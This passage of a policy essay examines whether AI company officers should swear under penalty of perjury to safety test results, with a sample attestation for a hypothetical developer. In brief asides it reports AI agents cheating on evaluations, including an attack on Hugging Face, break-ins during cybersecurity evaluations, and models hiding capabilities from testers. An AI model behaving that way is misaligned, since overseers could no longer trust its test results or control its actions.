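Two days after Wiener introduced the bill, Chris Lengerich (2024) warned that an honest developer whose prediction about a model was wrong "might go to jail". He was mistaken about the law, because an honest prediction that turns out to be wrong is not perjury. But he also expected such uncertain judgements to be slow and expensive to litigate, and he was probably right. Honest signers therefore risk little by swearing to a score, which an investigator can quickly look up, but more by swearing to a forecast, which experts could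 dispute indefinitely.

An oath also costs the state little, because it needs only a form and somewhere to file it, and prosecutors spend money only when they suspect a lie. Senators discussed a more expensive arrangement in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Those auditors might find an honest mistake, which an oath would not reveal.

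Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that without outside assurance, the minimum standard of safety rests on "developer-made promises". An oath does not provide that assurance, because the promise still comes from the developer. The low cost of an oath is a good reason to add one to reports that companies already file, but not to do without inspectors.

### Something for employees to contradict

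An oath should make insiders more willing to speak because it gives them a specific false statement to report. If the chief technology officer of Larch has sworn to a score of 12 and an engineer saw 35, she can point to the sentence that is false. Without a sworn statement, she has only her opinion that Larch is careless, and her manager may disagree. A clear violation also puts her in a stronger position under whistleblower laws.

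Most of this benefit comes from having a definite statement, which a published system card containing the same number would provide without an oath. A sworn statement filed in confidence could be less useful than the card, because the engineer might never see it. Some engineers might also hesitate to report a colleague who could go to prison, though they would readily report a company that could only be fined. The argument is strongest if the people who ran the tests can read what the officer signed.

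### Who has to show that a model is safe?

Developers have the model, the test data and many of the experts. Outsiders can easily miss a danger, and some possible harms are irreversible. So it seems that developers should have to show that their models are safe, rather than leaving the public to show that they are dangerous.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) reaches this conclusion and proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk, such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, and require developers to present evidence that they are below it. Nuclear reactor designers in the United States must similarly show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers could present their evidence through the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues propose.

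However, an oath would not shift the burden of proof to the developer. Larch's officer could truthfully swear that the model scored 35, and Larch could then release it. If she swore instead that the model was safe, the state would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in law, that this was false and that she did not believe it.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a law that would shift the burden of proof to AI companies, because they have the evidence. A company would commit a crime if its AI system caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. British law already places this burden on large organisations that fail to prevent fraud. The burden-of-proof argument therefore supports requiring a regulator's approval or creating an offence like Slabe's, but it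 gives almost no support to requiring an oath.

### Is the lie already illegal, and would anyone be convicted?

An oath adds little except ceremony if existing law already punishes false statements. This objection is strong against a federal oath, since section 1001 already covers such statements, but much weaker in California, where SB 53's penalties are only civil.

Civil suits are another deterrent. Lawfare explains that courts often treat the violation of a safety law as powerful evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. A developer that had broken a ban on false safety statements could therefore struggle to defend itself after a disaster. But nobody can sue over an injury that hasn't happened, so these suits do little about a lie discovered before it causes harm.

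A related objection is that an officer has little reason to fear a crime that prosecutors rarely charge and can seldom prove. Slabe expects few convictions under his own proposal but says its purpose is to change how companies behave, and supporters of an oath can say the same. But convictions would be rare whether the oath had stopped officers from lying or nobody had caught them, so supporters would need other evidence that the oath works, such as audits that compare sworn scores with log files.

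The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Its proposed bill would let victims sue, individually or in groups, within six years of discovering an injury. Victims would not have to prove what an officer knew, and the company would have a reason to make the model safer as well as to describe it honestly. The difficulty of proving intent is a good reason not to rely on an oath alone. But strict liability deters the worst disasters least, because the damages from an epidemic could exceed everything the developer owns.

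### What a cautious lawyer would advise

Suppose Larch's chief technology officer asks her lawyer how to avoid a perjury charge. The lawyer could tell her to be honest, keep her statement vague, avoid tests that might contradict it, and stop her staff from putting doubts in emails. The last three would leave everyone else knowing less about the model. Lengerich predicted in 2024 that fear of perjury charges would discourage companies from collecting evidence, because fear of liability already makes some of them hostile to internal investigations.

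Legislators can address vague statements and missing tests by prescribing both the statement and the tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a separate bill from SB 315, would also make it a violation to omit a material fact from a certification.

Civil lawsuits already discourage engineers from writing down their doubts, and an oath would make this worse. A safety reviewer would want to read an email in which an engineer admits that she can't rule out a danger, but the lawyer for the officer under oath would much prefer that it didn't exist. Nobody can order an engineer to record a doubt. This is still the most serious objection to an oath because the damage would be so hard to detect, since an auditor may notice a missing log file but has no way to notice a worry that nobody wrote down.

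The officer could also have a subordinate sign, or deliberately avoid hearing bad news. A law can prevent delegation by specifying the signer's rank, as SB 1047 did. Deliberate ignorance is harder to address, because prosecutors would have to show that the officer suspected the truth.

Slabe points to a stricter approach in two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). In both, the Court upheld a senior officer's conviction for what employees had done, without requiring prosecutors to show that the officer had known about it. An officer could avoid conviction by showing he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Penalties could be small. John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with a rat-infested warehouse, had to pay $250.

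Applying this rule to attestations would remove the incentive for officers to stay ignorant. But honest officers could then be criminally liable for what their staff did, so supporters could no longer say that an oath threatens only liars. Supporters have to choose between protecting every honest signer and catching every officer who preferred not to know.

### A weak test with a strong signature

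An oath supports only the signer's honesty, but people may read "under penalty of perjury" as a sign that the result is reliable. If the test was too easy, such as a quiz on school chemistry, they could trust the model more than they should. This would matter most with busy officials who want a reason not to inspect.

One objection is that an oath could lead officials to trust a poor test too much. It is unclear how often this would happen. Officials already rely on unsworn system cards, and a sworn description of the test would at least let an expert see how poor it was. The objection is convincing when an officer swears only to a conclusion or a score, but less so when she also swears to how the company got the score.

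### A prosecutor with a grudge

A large developer makes hundreds of factual claims a year, and some will be wrong. A prosecutor who disliked the company could choose which of them to investigate. Lengerich suggested that an authoritarian government might use SB 1047 to control speech. Prosecutors must prove a knowing lie, which protects an honest officer from conviction but not from subpoenas and legal bills.

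The best reply is that hostile prosecutors already have many other laws they can use. Slabe notes that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under the state's consumer-protection laws, after 15 states had demanded records from the company. An oath would add one more possible charge and, more importantly, a named person to charge. It would add modestly to the government's power and more to that person's risk.

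### Small companies and open-weight models

A small company may need much the same legal advice and record-keeping as a large one, but has less revenue to pay for them. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, made this objection to SB 1047 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He also argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody misuses it, and he expected fear of the law to make researchers avoid promising work.

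Two proposals set financial thresholds that few start-ups come near, which addresses most of the objection about small companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, applies its framework and audit duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested covering companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for training, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

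Howard is right that nobody can guarantee how people will use a model. An oath about test results wouldn't require that guarantee, but an oath about safeguards could be a problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

If Larch published its model's parameters, its officer could truthfully swear to a score of 2 with safeguards, but that score might no longer apply an hour later. Larch would have to report the 35 as well. A competitor that kept its model on its own servers could reasonably give more weight to the lower score. This puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage but reflects a real difference in risk.

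### Objections to mandatory testing itself

Leading developers no longer object to testing itself. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits without endorsing the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

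OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should be able to stop a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the evaluator in OpenAI's federal framework could not block a model, whereas Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Each week a release is delayed uses up some of that time. Ball also thinks companies learn from real use how to improve their safeguards, so a delay could slow progress on safety too.

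Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it might prevent. Suppose a month's delay costs Larch and its customers $50 million. A review that guards against a $1 billion loss is worth that cost only if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least 5 percentage points. For an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points is enough. Delay is therefore a good argument against reviewing every model, but a weak one against reviewing models that might help someone start an epidemic, provided the review reduces the risk.

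**The state lacks expertise.** Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience with frontier AI, and that senior officials had fired the new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Ball proposes that the government license private auditors, who could pay higher salaries.

AISI's cyber ranges show that a government can hire capable testers. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that private assessors could eventually take over much of the work, but says the government must keep the authority to act when they fail. A shortage of knowledge about what works would be harder to fix than a shortage of staff. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals for governing AI and found no consensus on which techniques reduce its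 risks most effectively.

**Political misuse.** In June, according to Ball, the administration had withdrawn public access to Fable and limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few companies, yet nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. Officials who can block a release without published criteria could easily favour their friends.

Americans for Responsible Innovation supported screening models before release, but recommended that reviewers step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could choose the official who heard a developer's challenge to an emergency order. Until the order became final, a court could generally consider only constitutional claims. Better procedures would reduce this danger, but any power to block a release carries some of it.

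If a model's release depends on a test score, the company has a reason to train the model for the test, and the score may stop measuring the danger. Models can also cheat without anyone telling them to. Slabe describes the attack on Hugging Face as part of an effort by OpenAI's agents to cheat on an evaluation.

Regulators can keep the test questions secret and change them often, but secrecy makes Ball's problem worse because companies can't prepare for a standard they can't see. A regulator could publish what the tests cover and keep only the questions secret, as school examiners do. This would help, but companies would still have a reason to aim for the pass mark.

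### Which objections does an attestation avoid?

The table compares a system where the government must approve each model with one where an officer only swears to the company's own tests.

| Objection | Government approval | Sworn attestation alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Weeks or months of review | Mostly avoided, apart from the time needed to check records |
| **Lack of expertise** | Officials have to judge the model before release | Avoided at first, though an investigator may need experts later |
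| **Political misuse** | Officials can keep a model off the market | No power to block, but selective prosecution is possible |
| **Tests as targets** | The company needs a pass | Weaker without a pass mark, though a good score still helps sales |

Sworn attestation avoids most of these problems because it gives the government no power over the release, but this also means it can't stop a company from releasing a model that the company honestly reports is dangerous. It is also the system most open to the objection about missing tests, since Larch could avoid making an awkward statement by not running the test.

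As a compromise, a legislature could require certain tests and a sworn report of the results without making the company wait for approval. Larch could then no longer skip the nerve-agent test, and no official could delay the release. But the government would still have to decide which tests to require.

### Would candour fall?

Much of the dispute is over the factual question of how an oath would change companies' behavior. Supporters expect it to make reports more honest and critics expect companies to look less hard for problems, but an oath could have both effects.

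Suppose Larch's model is dangerous. The government learns this from Larch only if Larch runs a test that shows it and then reports the result honestly. Say that without an oath, Larch would run the test 90% of the time and report it honestly 80% of the time:

0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

Now suppose an oath raises honest reporting to 95%. If Larch tests as often as before, the government learns of the danger 85.5% of the time. If Larch runs the test only 70% of the time, that falls to 66.5%, which is worse than having no oath. The oath makes no difference if Larch runs the test about 76% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show what researchers would have to measure and why an oath is more likely to help if the law requires the test.

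Existing evidence doesn't settle the question, because participants in the laboratory experiments on oaths had no way to avoid learning the truth. Comparing states would also be difficult, because the same few companies operate in all of them. If New York required an oath and California didn't, Larch would probably run one set of tests for both.

Auditors could count the tests and written objections at each company before and after a law took effect, but fewer objections might mean that engineers had become more guarded or that the models had become safer.

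### Should an officer face prison for this?

Better evidence would not settle whether a false attestation deserves prison. Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a criminal conviction publicly condemns what someone did. On this view, a knowing lie about a weapons test deserves punishment even if punishing it deters nobody. Ordinary Americans sign their tax returns under penalties of perjury, and it is hard to see why someone attesting to what information a model can provide about nerve agents should face a lesser penalty.

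An opponent of the oath can agree that lying is wrong but think prison is too harsh when the lie has harmed no one. She might also think it unfair to punish only the signer when a board and a dozen managers pushed for the release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who willfully violated an emergency order could get up to ten years in prison. For a knowingly false transparency report, the bill itself provides only civil penalties, although section 1001 might also apply. The bill thus treats defying an order as worse than lying in a report. A critic could point out that an official who believes a false report may never issue the order.

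## How could an attestation be worded so that it can be tested?

An investigator can test an attestation if it lists specific facts that can be checked against records, such as every test run on a named version of a model, and separates them from the company's opinion of what they mean. Shorter wordings tend to be impossible to check or too easy to satisfy.

### Two wordings that fail

The shortest wording would be "The model is safe." No officer can know this, and even after a disaster a prosecutor would have to show that the officer hadn't believed it. The wording also favours careless signers, because an officer who understands how little tests show might refuse to sign, while a less thoughtful colleague would sign.

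"We complied with our safety framework in all material respects" seems better, because an auditor can compare what Larch did with what it promised in the framework. But Larch wrote the framework and can change it. Suppose the model scores 35 on 5 March, when the danger threshold is 20. Larch raises the threshold to 40 on 18 March and releases the model on 20 March, and its officer signs the statement on 21 March. Her statement could well be true. Because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish such a change, the public might read her statement before learning that Larch raised the threshold.

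The phrase "in all material respects" also lets the signer decide which departures matter, and the statement can be no more precise than the framework itself. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces.

### An illustrative attestation

The text below is an example written for this reference and does not come from any law or bill. It assumes that a statute authorises the attestation and names the risk areas.

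> **Part A. Facts, under penalty of perjury**
>
> I am the chief technology officer of Larch. I declare under penalty of perjury that, to my knowledge after the inquiry described in clause 7, Part A and its schedules are true and complete.
>
> 1. **Model.** This attestation covers Larch-4, checkpoint 88, with safeguards version 7. Schedule 1 gives the hash of each.
> 2. **Runs.** Schedule 2 lists every run of a test for chemical, biological or cyberattack capability, or for evading human control, that Larch started on any checkpoint of Larch-4, or that an outside tester reported to Larch. It includes unfavourable and abandoned runs.
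> 3. **Results.** For each run, Schedule 2 gives the date, checkpoint, test version, tools, number of attempts, scoring rule and result, both with and without safeguards. Larch has written "not measured" where it has no result.
> 4. **Thresholds.** Schedule 2 gives the danger threshold in force when each run started. ☐ No run exceeded its threshold. ☒ These runs exceeded their thresholds: N-2, N-4.
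> 5. **Internal use and incidents.** Larch's staff first used Larch-4 for work other than testing on 14 February. Schedule 3 lists every known occasion on which Larch-4 acted outside a test environment without permission.
> 6. **Known limits.** Schedule 4 lists every reason a tester or reviewer gave Larch for thinking these results may understate what the model can do, with Larch's response.
> 7. **Inquiry.** Before signing, I read the schedules, chose ten results at random and compared them with their log files. I asked each Larch employee who ran a test whether any run or doubt was missing. Schedule 5 contains their signed answers.
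>
> **Part B. Judgement, not under penalty of perjury**
>
> 8. Larch judges that Larch-4 is fit for release with safeguards version 7, for the reasons in the attached safety case.
>
> **Part C. Notice to the signer**
>
> A knowing and material falsehood in Part A is a crime, but an honest mistake is not. By law, Larch must correct Part A within seven days of learning that it was wrong, or that a new run has exceeded a threshold.

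### What the clauses do

Clause 1 ties the oath to one checkpoint and one set of safeguards. In its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, similarly asked federal software suppliers for a product's name, version number and release date. But it treated an attestation as binding for future versions until the supplier gave notice. That makes sense for development practices, which may stay the same for years, but the next checkpoint of a model may get a very different score. Larch would therefore have to sign again for each new model, and probably each time it loosened a filter. For a filter change, a legislature might accept a one-page supplement with the new scores.

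Clauses 2 and 3 require a complete list so that the signer doesn't have to judge what is important. Makers of many medical devices sign a much shorter statement, FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, which includes the words "no material fact has been omitted". That wording covers almost anything, but a company that left out a bad result can argue that the result wasn't material. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to publish the results of each catastrophic risk assessment they conducted under their framework, so Larch might not have to mention a test it ran outside its framework.

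Part of Larch's Schedule 2 might look like this, with a threshold of 20 for every run:

| Run | Date | Effort | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N-1** | 3 March | One attempt per question, no tools | 12 | Not measured |
| **N-2** | 5 March | Five attempts per question, web browser | 35 | 2 |
| **N-3** | 9 March | Same as N-2 | Abandoned after 40 questions, 15 correct | Not measured |
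| **N-4** | 11 March | Same as N-2 | 33 | 3 |

Without the list, Larch could have truthfully reported only the score of 12. The list should include abandoned runs because Larch could otherwise stop any run that was heading over the threshold and leave it out. In run N-3, for example, the model had answered 15 of 40 questions correctly when the run was abandoned, a rate that would give a score of about 38 out of 100.

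The drawback is that the law has to define a run. If only official tests counted, Larch could leave out tests with unfavorable results by calling them experiments. A reasonable definition might be any use of a test's questions that produced a score, or would have produced one if Larch had let it finish. Larch may run automated tests hundreds of times during training, so Schedule 2 would have to be a data file.

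Clause 4 borrows from pesticide regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flagging of studies for potential adverse effects* (2014), a company that submits certain animal studies must sign a statement either that the study "neither meets nor exceeds any of the applicable criteria" or that it meets specific criteria, which the statement must name. One criterion is a statistically significant increase in any type of tumour. The signer must disclose a bad result but doesn't have to say whether the pesticide is dangerous.

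However, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the pesticide criteria, while Larch chooses its own threshold. Clause 4 uses the threshold in force when each run started, so Larch wouldn't benefit from raising it to 40 afterwards. Larch could still benefit by setting it at 40 before the first run, unless a regulator set the threshold instead.

Clause 5 covers events that test scores leave out, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

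Clause 6 covers only the doubts that people raised with Larch, which is less than one of the device rules requires. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), makers of some higher-risk devices certify that they have made "a reasonable search of all information known or otherwise available" about problems with that type of device. A similar clause for AI would require Larch to look for better elicitation methods that others had found. That would be valuable, but new methods appear so often that an officer could hardly be sure she had found them all.

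Part B keeps the company's judgement out of the oath. Some real certifications mix facts with judgement. In a federal rule for hazardous waste facilities, which J. J. Keller's *What are the certification requirements?* (2025) reproduces, the signer certifies under penalty of law that she has personally examined an audit report. She also certifies that she believes the facility complies with the rules and "will continue to comply". An investigator could find out whether she had examined the report, but would find it much harder to test her belief about the future.

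### How much must the signer have asked?

An officer who deliberately avoided learning the facts can still truthfully attest "to my knowledge." Other regulated industries use stronger wording. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* rule for chemical accident plans requires an inquiry, and in the water-permit certification in eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations, the signer states whom they asked.

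| Form | Wording | Could someone who asked nobody sign truthfully? |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal software** | "to the best of my knowledge" | Probably |
| **Medical devices** | "I believe to the best of my knowledge" | Probably |
| **Chemical accident plans** | "belief formed after reasonable inquiry" | No, but people may disagree about what was reasonable |
| **Water permits** | "Based on my inquiry of the person or persons who manage the system" | No |

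Clause 7 goes further than the water-permit certification by requiring an officer to swear to the details of her inquiry. If Larch's officer never asked her testers, their answers would be missing or forged, and a prosecutor could charge her with lying about the inquiry, which is much easier to prove than deliberate ignorance.

The testers' answers may also reveal doubts that nobody wrote down. An engineer who avoids putting her worries in emails would still have to answer the officer's question in writing. She might answer "no" to protect her job, so the clause helps only if the company's culture or whistleblower law makes it reasonably safe to answer "yes".

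All this takes time. CISA estimated that its form took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the data, and clause 7 would surely take longer. But Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his industry group, SAFECode, had not found the federal software attestation "especially burdensome", because companies with mature security programmes already produce the records. An industry group has little reason to understate the burden on its members. For Larch, too, much of the burden would depend on whether it already kept good logs.

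### Who signs, and when?

An early draft of CISA's software attestation form let the chief executive delegate signing, and the next draft allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, according to Federal News Network. The final form allowed a designee again. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* explains that an industry coalition had objected to the burden on large suppliers, which might have to sign forms for many products. That objection is weaker for frontier developers, which release only a few models a year.

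A law can also leave open who must sign. EPA's *Who should sign the certification statement?* notes that the agency's rules on chemical accident plans don't specify a signer. This would be a mistake for AI, because Larch could choose a junior employee who knows little about the tests.

If several people swore to the attestation, a false score would be harder to hide, but each could claim to have relied on the others, and a junior engineer who feared prison might tell her boss less. In the illustration, only the chief technology officer swears. The testers sign plain answers about their own work, which an investigator can use as evidence of what the officer knew.

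The officer should sign before release, while a bad result can still stop the launch. But Larch's staff had been using the model for more than a month before its 20 March release, and the attestation discloses that use only after it happened. To cover that period, the law could require a confidential attestation before widespread internal use and a second one at release.

The date is hard to choose because a model spreads through a company gradually and its checkpoints keep changing. The trigger could be the first day that more than a fixed number of employees use the model, or the first day that it can change the company's own code. Larch would also have to do the paperwork for some models it never released.

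### Corrections and honest mistakes

Part C puts the duty to correct errors in the law rather than in the officer's oath. In the CISA form, signers attested that the supplier "will notify" agencies if it stopped following the listed practices. But a promise is a lie only if the person making it doesn't mean to keep it. If the law imposes the duty on Larch directly, a prosecutor or regulator only has to show that Larch knew about the error and missed the deadline.

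A duty to correct an attestation must also specify who must be notified. An earlier CISA draft would have required suppliers to notify "all impacted agencies". After the coalition objected, CISA narrowed this to agencies that had received the form. An AI law could avoid the problem by having developers send corrections to the office that holds the attestation and requiring that office to publish them.

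Companies may hesitate to correct a sworn statement if prosecutors can use the correction as a confession. A legislature could bar that use when the company comes forward before anyone has questioned the statement. This would encourage honesty, but it would also protect an officer who knowingly swore to a false result, launched the model on time and confessed a month later. So the protection should probably apply only to corrections made before release, or to errors the officer didn't know about when she signed.

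Perjury law already protects an officer who makes an honest mistake, but it helps to state this in the attestation. The water-permit wording in City of Mesa's *Industrial Pretreatment Accuracy Certification* warns of fines and imprisonment "for knowing violations". Part C makes the same point more plainly, and similar wording in SB 1047 might have calmed some of the fears about the bill.

### Perjury for facts, civil penalties for judgements

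An officer who lies in Part A risks prison. Part B needs a different rule, because a misleading safety case can do a lot of damage even if every score in Part A is right. Illinois has a suitable rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, with an exception for good faith. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million and a later one as much as $3 million, though private citizens can't sue under the law.

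The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its transparency report. That wording would suit Part B less well, because what the company knew is the hardest thing to prove.

Separating the two parts gives Larch a reason to move bad news into Part B, for example by dismissing a high score there as "inconclusive". It may do so, but clause 3 still requires the score in Part A. The larger drawback is that nobody has sworn that the model is fit for release, which is what the public cares about most.

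### What the public can see

Larch can publish its scores, but the nerve-agent questions and the model's best answers belong in a confidential annex, because publishing them would help poisoners. The oath should expressly cover the annex, and the public version should list the records in the annex so that outsiders know they exist.

The FRONTIER Act's July text goes further than SB 53 here. A developer that redacted part of a transparency report would have to keep the redacted material for five years and also send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An investigator could then compare the two versions without relying on Larch's copy. But each extra copy of a dangerous annex increases the risk of theft. For the transcripts, it may be safer for Larch to keep the files and send the government only their hashes.

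Secrecy also makes it harder for insiders to notice a lie. Each tester should at least be able to read the lines of Schedule 2 that describe her own runs.

### Which objections does this draft answer?

Most of the draft consists of dates, versions and scores, which addresses the objection that a lawyer would make the statement vague. The draft also prevents Larch from misleading with true answers by reporting only the score with safeguards, choosing the lowest of four runs, or hiding that testers made little effort in N-1. An honest officer can sign even if the model is dangerous, because she swears only to what Larch found.

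The form does much less about tests that Larch never runs, because the officer could truthfully sign a short Schedule 2. Only a separate duty to test would solve that. The form also cannot reveal an unlogged run that everyone involved agrees to hide, or a capability that the model conceals from its testers.

A hostile prosecutor might find this draft more useful than a vague one. Schedule 2 could contain thousands of entries, some of them wrong, and each would be a possible reason for a subpoena. An honest officer should avoid conviction, but she could still spend a year answering questions about a mistyped date.
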